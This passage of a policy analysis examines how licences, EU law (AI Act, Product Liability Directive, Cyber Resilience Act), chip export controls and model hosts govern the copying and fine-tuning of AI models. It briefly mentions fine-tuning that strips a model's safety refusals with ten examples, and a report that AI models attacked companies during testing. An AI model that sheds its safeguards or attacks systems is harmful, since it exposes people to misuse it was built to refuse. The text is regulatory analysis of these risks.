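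McDuff and colleagues attribute the growth to a few prominent projects, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, and their many derivatives. This is modest evidence that the duty to pass on licence terms is effective, at least for people who publish openly. But attaching the right label is easy, and these figures do not show whether anyone obeys the restrictions.

Competition may be pushing developers towards fewer restrictions. In August 2026 Meta released a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), called this an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". Saini notes in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026) that Meta was trying to win developers back from Chinese rivals such as Kimi K3. The older Llama models keep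 their restrictions, but companies that want to avoid them can now use Muse Glimmer instead.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

A copyright licence works only if the developer has a copyright, and it is doubtful that developers have one in model weights. Courts have long protected source code, but Chae and colleagues report no settled precedent on weights. They think protection is less likely for weights because copyright requires a human author and a computer calculates the weights during training. A developer could reply that people chose the data and the training method. Courts would have to decide whether those choices make the weights a human work.

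Without copyright, the developer would have to rely mainly on contract, which generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who accepts Meta's terms before downloading Llama has made an agreement, but someone who gets the file from a friend may not have. After users posted the original LLaMA weights online in 2023, Meta might have had a contract claim against them, but probably not against the strangers who downloaded the copies.

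Open RAIL-M's use restrictions are particularly vulnerable to uncertainty about copyright. BigScience applied them to the model and its derivatives, whose copyright is uncertain, but exempted the accompanying code, which courts would readily protect.

### Who would sue, and whom

Even if the weights have an owner, enforcement depends on that owner, or someone the owner appoints, being willing to go to court, as Contractor and colleagues acknowledge. A public regulator can act for people who have no contract with anyone, but it is much less clear what a victim can do under a RAIL. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) imagines that a company improves a BigScience model and a customer uses the improved version to harass him. He could not tell from the licence whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company had any duty to act. The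 licence requires the company to make the restrictions enforceable, but does not clearly require anyone to enforce them.

Better drafting could settle who enforces the terms. Mitchell suggests a licence that obliges each developer in the chain to enforce them and report suspected violations, and that lets the people harmed bring their own claims. Drafting would not help much with detecting violations, however, because a developer has no record of what someone does with a model on a home computer. Contractor and colleagues suggest annual audits or regular reports from licensees, which a developer could plausibly demand of fifty corporate customers but not of a million anonymous downloaders.

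The terms also do little to stop a determined criminal. A fraudster who already risks prison is unlikely to worry about a breach of contract, and may have no money to pay damages. A developer who sued and won might get only a court order telling the fraudster to stop.

The usual reply is that many users are companies with assets, reputations and lawyers who read licences. Contractor and colleagues expect such firms to police themselves because litigation is expensive. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can deter people who can be found and held to account. This seems right, and it matters for the everyday harms that concerned Malgieri and Pasquale. An employer that wants to screen job applicants with a model is much more likely than a fraudster to ask its lawyers first, and Open RAIL-M forbids uses that discriminate on legally protected grounds.

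An employer can avoid a model's use restriction by choosing one of the many good models under Apache 2.0. When only some developers impose a restriction, companies may therefore switch models more often than they change how they use AI.

### Tracing Kimi inside Composer 2

Composer 2, the coding model that Anysphere built for its Cursor tool on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, shows how licence terms work on a prominent and wealthy company. Cursor launched it in March 2026 without mentioning Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the model's origin after users noticed references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computation that went into the final model.

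A less established source, besthub.dev's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, adds technical evidence. Moonshot staff reportedly tested Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for a model to process, and found it identical to Kimi's. They then publicly questioned whether Cursor had complied with the licence.

Kimi K2.5 came with a modified MIT licence that requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the same thresholds. Press estimates put Cursor's revenue at around $2 billion a year, or more than $160 million a month, well over the revenue threshold.

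Moonshot did not pursue the matter in public. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it congratulated the Cursor team and said Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". That arrangement may have replaced the attribution duty, in which case Cursor did not break the licence. Outsiders cannot tell, because the agreement is private. If Cursor broke the licence, Moonshot was free to overlook it, and may have preferred a prominent customer to a lawsuit. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5 on the same base.

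Cursor was also an unusually easy case because it sells its product openly and its customers are programmers, who are good at spotting such clues. Outsiders would have had far less to find if a firm had used a modified Kimi only internally. Kimi's licence also restricts no uses, so even with a complete record of Composer 2's origins, Moonshot would have had no grounds under the licence to object to what Cursor's customers did with the model.

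## European Union duties for those who change or supply AI

Moonshot could overlook any breach of its Kimi licence, but in the European Union (EU), a firm that sells a product built on somebody else's model also has public duties that the model's developer cannot waive. The EU does not require a general production licence to make, copy or alter an AI system. Instead, three laws assign responsibility for these systems, mainly according to what each person does in the supply chain. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the models inside them, the Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products.

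### Roles in the AI Act

Most duties under the AI Act fall on the provider. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name or trademark, "whether for payment or free of charge" (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* page). An importer is based in the EU and markets a system bearing the name of someone outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available, such as a shop. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as a hospital does when it runs diagnostic software. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, according to Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*.

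The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the Act's definition of making a model available, which covers any supply "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or unpaid. A company that gives a model away to attract customers for its other services can therefore be a provider, while somebody who posts an altered model for fun probably is not. The provider's location makes no difference. A website does not become the provider merely by storing the file. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider.

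Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. These are systems used in fields such as hiring, education and biometrics, or built into products that already have safety rules. The provider must manage the risks, document the system and show before sale that it meets the Act's requirements. In most of the listed fields, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Some products, including many medical devices, need a certificate from an independent body, and for them the law works much like a production licence.

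These duties have not started yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law has been in force since 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

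### How a user or supplier becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, comes closest to a rule for replicators. It turns a distributor, importer, deployer or anyone else into the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- They substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
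- They change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The rule on changing a system's purpose could affect many ordinary users of open models, because they can change the purpose without training the model. For example, an employer that downloads a general-purpose chatbot and instructs it to rank job applicants would have to meet a provider's duties from December 2027. An inspector would find this hard to notice from outside, but a rejected applicant who suspected discrimination would have a reason to complain.

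When somebody else becomes the provider, the original provider loses that role for the specific system but still has to help. It must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use is enough, so cautious developers will probably include it. The employer would then have to assess the chatbot without the developer's help, though this is easier with open weights than with a closed model.

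Component suppliers must normally agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and help they will give. Article 25 exempts people who publish free and open-source tools, but not those who publish general-purpose models. The developer of an open model could hardly sign an agreement with every stranger who builds a high-risk system on it. What counts as a "substantial modification" is also unsettled. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported in June 2026 that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, was still developing guidelines on this.

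### What a free licence removes

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the AI Act, with large exceptions. The Act still applies if somebody markets the system or puts it into service as a high-risk one, so a provider who gives away hiring software must still follow the high-risk rules. It also applies if the system falls under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

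Article 53(2) separately exempts general-purpose models released under a free licence from some duties, unless they pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could do damage across the EU. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 such models, with another 126 that might qualify. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models.

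| Duty of the model's provider | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Free model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
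| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is based partly on the idea that an open model is already transparent. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so the two duties about data still apply.

Many models that people call open would not qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, alter and pass on the model, and the Commission gives a threshold on user numbers as an example of a disqualifying term. Llama 4's clause on companies with more than 700 million monthly users therefore seems to disqualify it. Apache 2.0 should meet the requirement. The Commission accepts proportionate, objective restrictions that protect safety or fundamental rights. Some of Open RAIL-M's bans on particular uses might therefore be allowed, though its ban on all medical advice would be harder to defend. A developer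 also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model, for example by offering it only on its own website with advertisements.

A developer can avoid being the provider of a model if it clearly rules out distribution and use in the EU, including inside other people's products. The duties for the model then move to whoever markets a product containing it in the EU. The restriction on Europeans in Meta's Llama 4 terms still lets them use products that contain the model, so Meta may still be the provider.

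### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible for a general-purpose model after someone else fine-tunes it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a change as an indication of this if it used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The guidelines do not bind courts or companies, but the Commission bases its own enforcement on them.

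If the original model was trained with 3×10^24 operations, a fine-tuner who uses more than a third of that amount (10^24 operations) becomes a provider. A fine-tuner who uses 10^21 operations is at a thousandth of the threshold.

Developers often keep their training figures secret. If a fine-tuner can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the Commission uses its general thresholds instead. This sets the line at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22, for any other. For the same original model, the fallback line would be about a thirtieth of 10^24. The change using 10^21 operations would still be far below it.

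A fine-tuner who becomes a provider has fairly limited duties if the original model was an ordinary one. They need to document only their change, and their copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the fine-tuner must also notify the Commission and take on all the duties in the last row of the table.

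### Whether computation tracks danger

The Commission chose to measure computation partly because it is a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily. It also expects a change this large to use a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and to alter the model in ways that firms building on it need to know about. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission adds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee what such a large change would do.

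It chose a fraction because fine-tuning a large model takes more computation than fine-tuning a small one on the same data. Training computation is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. If the fine-tuner adjusts the whole model, the number of weights cancels out:

modification ÷ original = (weights × new data) ÷ (weights × original data) = new data ÷ original data

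The test therefore depends roughly on whether the new data exceed a third of the old. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion words, the threshold would be 5 trillion. The change using 10^21 operations could include 5 billion new words, the equivalent of about 50,000 books.

The amount of new data is a poor guide to danger. Far fewer than 5 billion words can teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, while a company that trained a model on trillions of words of Estonian and Maltese literature might cross the threshold without making the model any more dangerous. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It accepts that few current modifications would meet the threshold, which it describes as forward-looking.

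The best defence of the test is that a fine-tuner who removes safeguards mostly exposes abilities that the original training created. If the original provider can foresee small changes but not large ones, it makes sense to hold that provider responsible for the small ones. A provider of an open model with systemic risk should then assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and assess that risk before release. But a model trained with 3×10^24 operations is below the systemic-risk threshold, so unless the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk, the rules for models require neither its developer nor the fine-tuner to assess the danger of the version without safeguards.

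The European Commission could in theory treat a small, dangerous change as significant, because the one-third threshold is only indicative. That would be awkward after its *General FAQ* said that fine-tuners become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed that threshold. It might also achieve little, since a new provider of an ordinary model released free of charge would have to produce a copyright policy and a summary of the new data, neither of which protects anyone from a model that will help with a crime.

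### Compensation for people whom a copy injures

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

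The new directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. It also covers digital manufacturing files, which tell a machine such as a 3D printer how to make an object. A firm that supplies a faulty design for a bicycle part could therefore be liable if a customer prints the part and it snaps. Information as such is not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". The directive does not say whether a file of model weights on its own is a product. Since a model in use is plainly software, a court would probably treat the file as a component of the finished product.

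A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes liable as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The amount of computation is irrelevant, so a change using 10^21 operations could be far too small to make somebody a provider under the AI Act and still make them a manufacturer under the directive. The Commission confirms in its guidelines that they do not apply to liability law.

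Those who modify a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part they did not change. This is easier to prove for physical goods than for AI. A mechanic who replaced the brakes can show that the steering failed, but fine-tuning may change weights throughout a model, and it is often unclear which weights produced a particular answer.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts must presume a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If something is excessively difficult to prove, courts must also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive gives the inner workings of AI as an example of this difficulty.

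Compensation covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used purely for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses, so it would not help with most of the everyday harms that Malgieri and Pasquale wanted licences to prevent. Companies cannot claim for their own losses.

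The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Putting such software on an open repository does not count as marketing it. If a manufacturer builds the software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for its defects and the software's author is not. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software, or asks for personal data in exchange and uses the data for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

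People who make products for their own use count as manufacturers too, but they can avoid liability by proving that they neither marketed the product nor put it into commercial service. Machinery law treats them differently.

### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep software and connected devices secure, generally with at least five years of support, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. The other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The European Commission explains that the Act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it commercially, and that software its maker does not monetise should not count as commercial.

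Commercial products depend heavily on free software that nobody sells, and the Act created the role of open-source software steward for the organisations that support it. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to specific free software intended for commercial use and ensures its viability. A foundation that maintains a widely used program would be a typical steward, but a hobbyist acting alone cannot be one because a steward must be an organisation.

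Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 13* lists stewards' duties. They must have a documented policy for secure development and for repairing flaws, and must cooperate with the authorities on request. They must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that they help develop the software. They must also report severe incidents affecting the systems they provide for its development. They do not need approval before publishing anything, and the authorities cannot fine them for breaking the Act.

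Without fines, the duties are easy to ignore, but a small foundation also has less reason to abandon a project. The definition leaves some doubt about who is covered. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Commission did not clarify whether organisations that give only incidental support are exempt.

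### A free model inside a talking bear

Suppose a company trains a language model with 3×10^24 operations and publishes it under Apache 2.0. The company earns nothing from the model itself but hopes to attract customers for its consulting services. A hobbyist uses 10^21 operations on rented chips to fine-tune the model to chat more freely and refuse less, then uploads the result free of charge. A toy firm installs the hobbyist's version in a talking bear. The bear suggests a dangerous game to a child, who is badly hurt.

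| | AI Act | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Copyright policy and data summary | Possibly covered, but can argue that the defect arose later | Probably outside, as it does not monetise the model |
| Hobbyist | Not a provider | Exempt | Outside |
| Toy firm | Provider of the AI system in the bear | Liable as manufacturer | Manufacturer |
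| Shop | Distributor | Liable if it cannot name its supplier or a responsible firm in the EU within a month | Distributor |

The child's family has a strong claim against the firm that made the toy bear. Parents can expect a toy not to suggest dangerous games, and courts consider how children foreseeably behave. The firm cannot excuse itself by blaming the software, because it chose to build that software into the bear. If the firm is outside the EU, the family can sue the importer. The law works here because the bear is a physical product that the family can trace through its brand, the shop and the receipt.

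The family will probably get nothing from the original developer or the hobbyist who modified its model. The developer can argue that the model had working safeguards when it was published. The hobbyist's change caused the harm, but he supplied it outside commerce. If he had charged five euros for each download, he could have been liable as a manufacturer, provided a court found his modification substantial. Charging would still not have made him the model's provider under the AI Act, because he used far too little computation.

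Because the toy firm cannot pass the cost on to the hobbyist, it has good reason to test the model first or choose a safer one. This may influence hobbyists indirectly if commercial users avoid models with no record of testing. The AI Act also requires the firm, among other things, to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Act's high-risk duties could apply from August 2028 if the AI counts as a safety component of the toy and the toy needs independent assessment.

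None of this deters a fraudster who downloads the hobbyist's version to write convincing scam letters. The fraud involves no product, manufacturer or shop, and the victims' losses are purely financial, so only ordinary criminal law is left, as in the United States.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission gained its main powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

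The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their models had attacked other companies during testing. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, some from Chinese companies, and noted that the requests did not establish any breach.

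These requests went to providers, and almost no one who fine-tunes a model counts as a provider. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. Firms could use the channel to report problems with an altered model, but the Office could act only against someone who had a legal duty.

A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling an open model might persuade the developer and the larger hosts to take the file down, but the copies already downloaded would remain.

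Article 25 has produced no high-risk cases because the duties it assigns do not start until December 2027. Court rulings on the new liability rules will take even longer, because someone must first buy a product, suffer harm and sue.

A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 affects copiers more directly. It forbids anyone to market, put into service or use AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Free software is not exempt. Someone who fine-tunes an open image model for this purpose and sells access therefore breaks the law, however little computation the change took. A person who runs the same model privately may be harder to penalise under the AI Act, because the Act does not count private users as deployers, though national criminal law may apply.

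General image generators may also fall under the ban. 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) cites the law firm Taylor Wessing's view that the ban could cover them if their safeguards are inadequate and users can predictably obtain such images without real technical changes. For an open model, much will depend on whether removing a safeguard counts as a real technical change. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027.

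The services that offer these images are fairly easy to find. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, mapped 181 "nudification" sites, which together averaged more than 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's global turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that, on the day the ban began, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop users from downloading illegal apps.

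## Chips, cloud services and model hosts

The hobbyist who altered the talking bear's model asked nobody's permission, but he had to rent chips. A model file does nothing until a computer runs it, and the computers that train the largest models are bulky, expensive and dependent on a handful of suppliers. Some researchers therefore think governments should control the hardware instead of trying to license the file.

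In November 2026, a new American export rule tightened the controls on advanced chips. It also deleted the export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Soon after the launch of Kimi K3, a technology editor argued in Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* that you "can't stop software at the border", but the editor's remedy was stronger defences, which would not require chip controls.

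### How much computing power a model needs

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text in the training data, and running it takes about two per weight for each piece it produces. The bear's model took 3×10^24 operations to train, which would be consistent with 33 billion weights trained on 15 trillion pieces of text. An answer 1,000 pieces long would then take about 7×10^13 operations, so training the model took as much computation as answering about 45 billion questions.

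An advanced data-centre chip can do very roughly 10^15 operations a second, though real systems rarely sustain that speed. At that speed, one chip would need 95 years to train the model and less than a tenth of a second to produce the answer. A thousand chips would finish the training in five weeks. The leading developers use far more. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give the example of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and say that each leading developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

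Altering a model takes much less computing power. The hobbyist's 10^21 operations would occupy one chip for about 12 days, and removing safeguards can take far less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that compromised a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for under $0.20. Hardware limits can therefore affect large training runs and services with millions of customers, but can hardly affect a small change to a finished model.

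A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML and a few others supply the manufacturing equipment. O'Gara and colleagues add that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them need not affect phones, cars or washing machines. The finished chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Gomes reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters, and China about 15 per cent.

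### Export licences for chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. To make these sales, a supplier needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. These export licences are the closest thing to a production licence for AI hardware today.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that somebody will pass them on. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files regular reports. The interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026, though the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could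 face penalties such as import restrictions.

Chips are easier to control than files, but people still smuggle them. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The US Department of Justice broke up the network. Buyers can also use larger numbers of weaker chips. According to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, three Chinese technology companies reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a new Nvidia graphics card in October 2026, for a total of over $35 billion.

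Governments also use export licences for purposes other than safety. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, an arrangement that Gomes calls legally contested. If a government is willing to sell permission to export chips, buyers may reasonably doubt that the chips are dangerous.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

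A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers as the United States tightened its controls on China. Data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers over the internet, which appeared to be lawful.

The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that Chinese-owned companies will get more than a set amount of computing power there. The same applies to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed can come under the rule if the data centre changes how it uses them. Data centres that already serve such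 customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates the limit to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. For the 16-bit numbers common in training, the limit is 7.5×10^17 operations a second. Chips at that limit, running at full speed, would train the bear's model in about 46 days but would take over four years to train a model that needs 10^26 operations. The limit therefore seems likely to obstruct frontier training while allowing almost any fine-tuning.

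The checks mostly concern ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers belong to the restricted group and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also covers a permitted customer who rents chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. It does not generally require anyone to find out whether a model is dangerous. A data centre would need a licence if a Chinese hospital group rented 400 of its chips, but an American criminal renting ten would go unnoticed.

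BIS's legal authority over rented computing is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS now says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice would have a plausible complaint, and a court might well ask why BIS wanted the bill if it already had the power.

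Checking identities is also difficult. *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*, by Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen, reports that Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. Anthropic did not allow these companies to use Claude. Renting hundreds of chips usually involves contracts and large payments, so it should be harder to do this under a false name than to open a chatbot account. But a customer can still act as a front for somebody else.

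### What model hosts can remove

A popular website can remove a model quickly and with little effort. Hugging Face can refuse or delete files under its own terms, without a court order. It had more than two million public models by 2025, as Gomes notes, so its decisions affect a large share of the models people can easily find.

A model host's legal duties are much lighter than a chip exporter's. Neither the June 2026 executive order nor the EU's AI Act requires a host to get permission before publishing somebody else's model. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and a host that knowingly leaves such content up can become liable. These rules would probably cover a model built to make the fake intimate images that the EU banned in December. A general model with its safeguards removed is harder to classify, because possessing or sharing it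 is usually legal.

Gomes would go further and make platforms liable for hosting models that run outside approved hardware. He also says the EU's new Product Liability Directive already makes hosts liable for foreseeable harm from unsafe models. That reading seems too broad, since the directive does not treat sharing free software on an open repository as putting it on the market.

A host could automatically test whether the models it publishes refuse dangerous requests. If each test took one chip an hour, testing two million models would take about 230 chips running for a year, which a large company could afford. But users can post a removed file elsewhere, much as they spread the first LLaMA model, so hosts can keep a dangerous model away from casual users much better than from determined ones.

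### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused the company of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that some experts doubted this second claim because the two models came out so close together.

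Moonshot did not immediately respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "entirely unfounded". Kratsios did not make clear how many chips he meant, and Moonshot had other sources of computing power. The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that Moonshot could use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba.

More detailed evidence appeared in November, when Bloomberg reported on documents filed with regulators in Beijing in which Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, notes that Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, the company signed the contracts within weeks of a public accusation from the White House, and the chips had reached China despite the ban.

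If each server held the usual eight chips, Moonshot rented 256, compared with about 20,000 in the Alibaba agreement. That is too few to explain how it trained a model as large as K3, and K3 was already public by then. According to the documents, each server was worth 13.5 million yuan, about 350 per cent above the American price. Export controls may therefore have made the chips scarce and expensive without keeping them out.

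The accusation about the Thai chips may reflect a gap in the rules as much as a failure to enforce them, because before November many lawyers thought a Chinese company could legally rent chips outside China. That gap is now narrower. In the week BIS announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. This is the best evidence so far that the rule changes what companies do, but it is one deal, and Moonshot may find the capacity elsewhere.

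### How long a cost barrier lasts

If controls on hardware mainly raise costs, their value depends on how quickly costs fall. Suppose that creating a capability costs C today, that an actor can spend B, and that the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the cost is C/g^t. The actor can afford the capability once this equals B, which gives:

t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(g)

A group with $5 million that wants to re-create a $500 million model needs the cost to fall 100-fold (C/B = 100). That would take 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold each year, and 2.6 years if it falls sixfold.

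| Cost today compared with the budget | g = 2.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 5.0 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 7.5 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

The value of g is very uncertain, and both 3 and 6 are assumptions. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of an image classifier whose training cost fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. If that figure reflects only better methods, cheaper hardware would raise it further. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30 per cent a year, which would bring the factor to about 2.5. So 3 is plausible, if slightly high, but image classifiers may be a poor guide to language models.

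The evidence for a factor of 6 is weaker. Gomes also cites Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a language model of fixed ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. These prices are for using finished models and reflect competition as well as technology, so they cannot simply be used as estimates of training costs. But a factor of 6 need not come from technology alone. If costs fall threefold a year and the actor's budget doubles each year, the gap shrinks sixfold a year.

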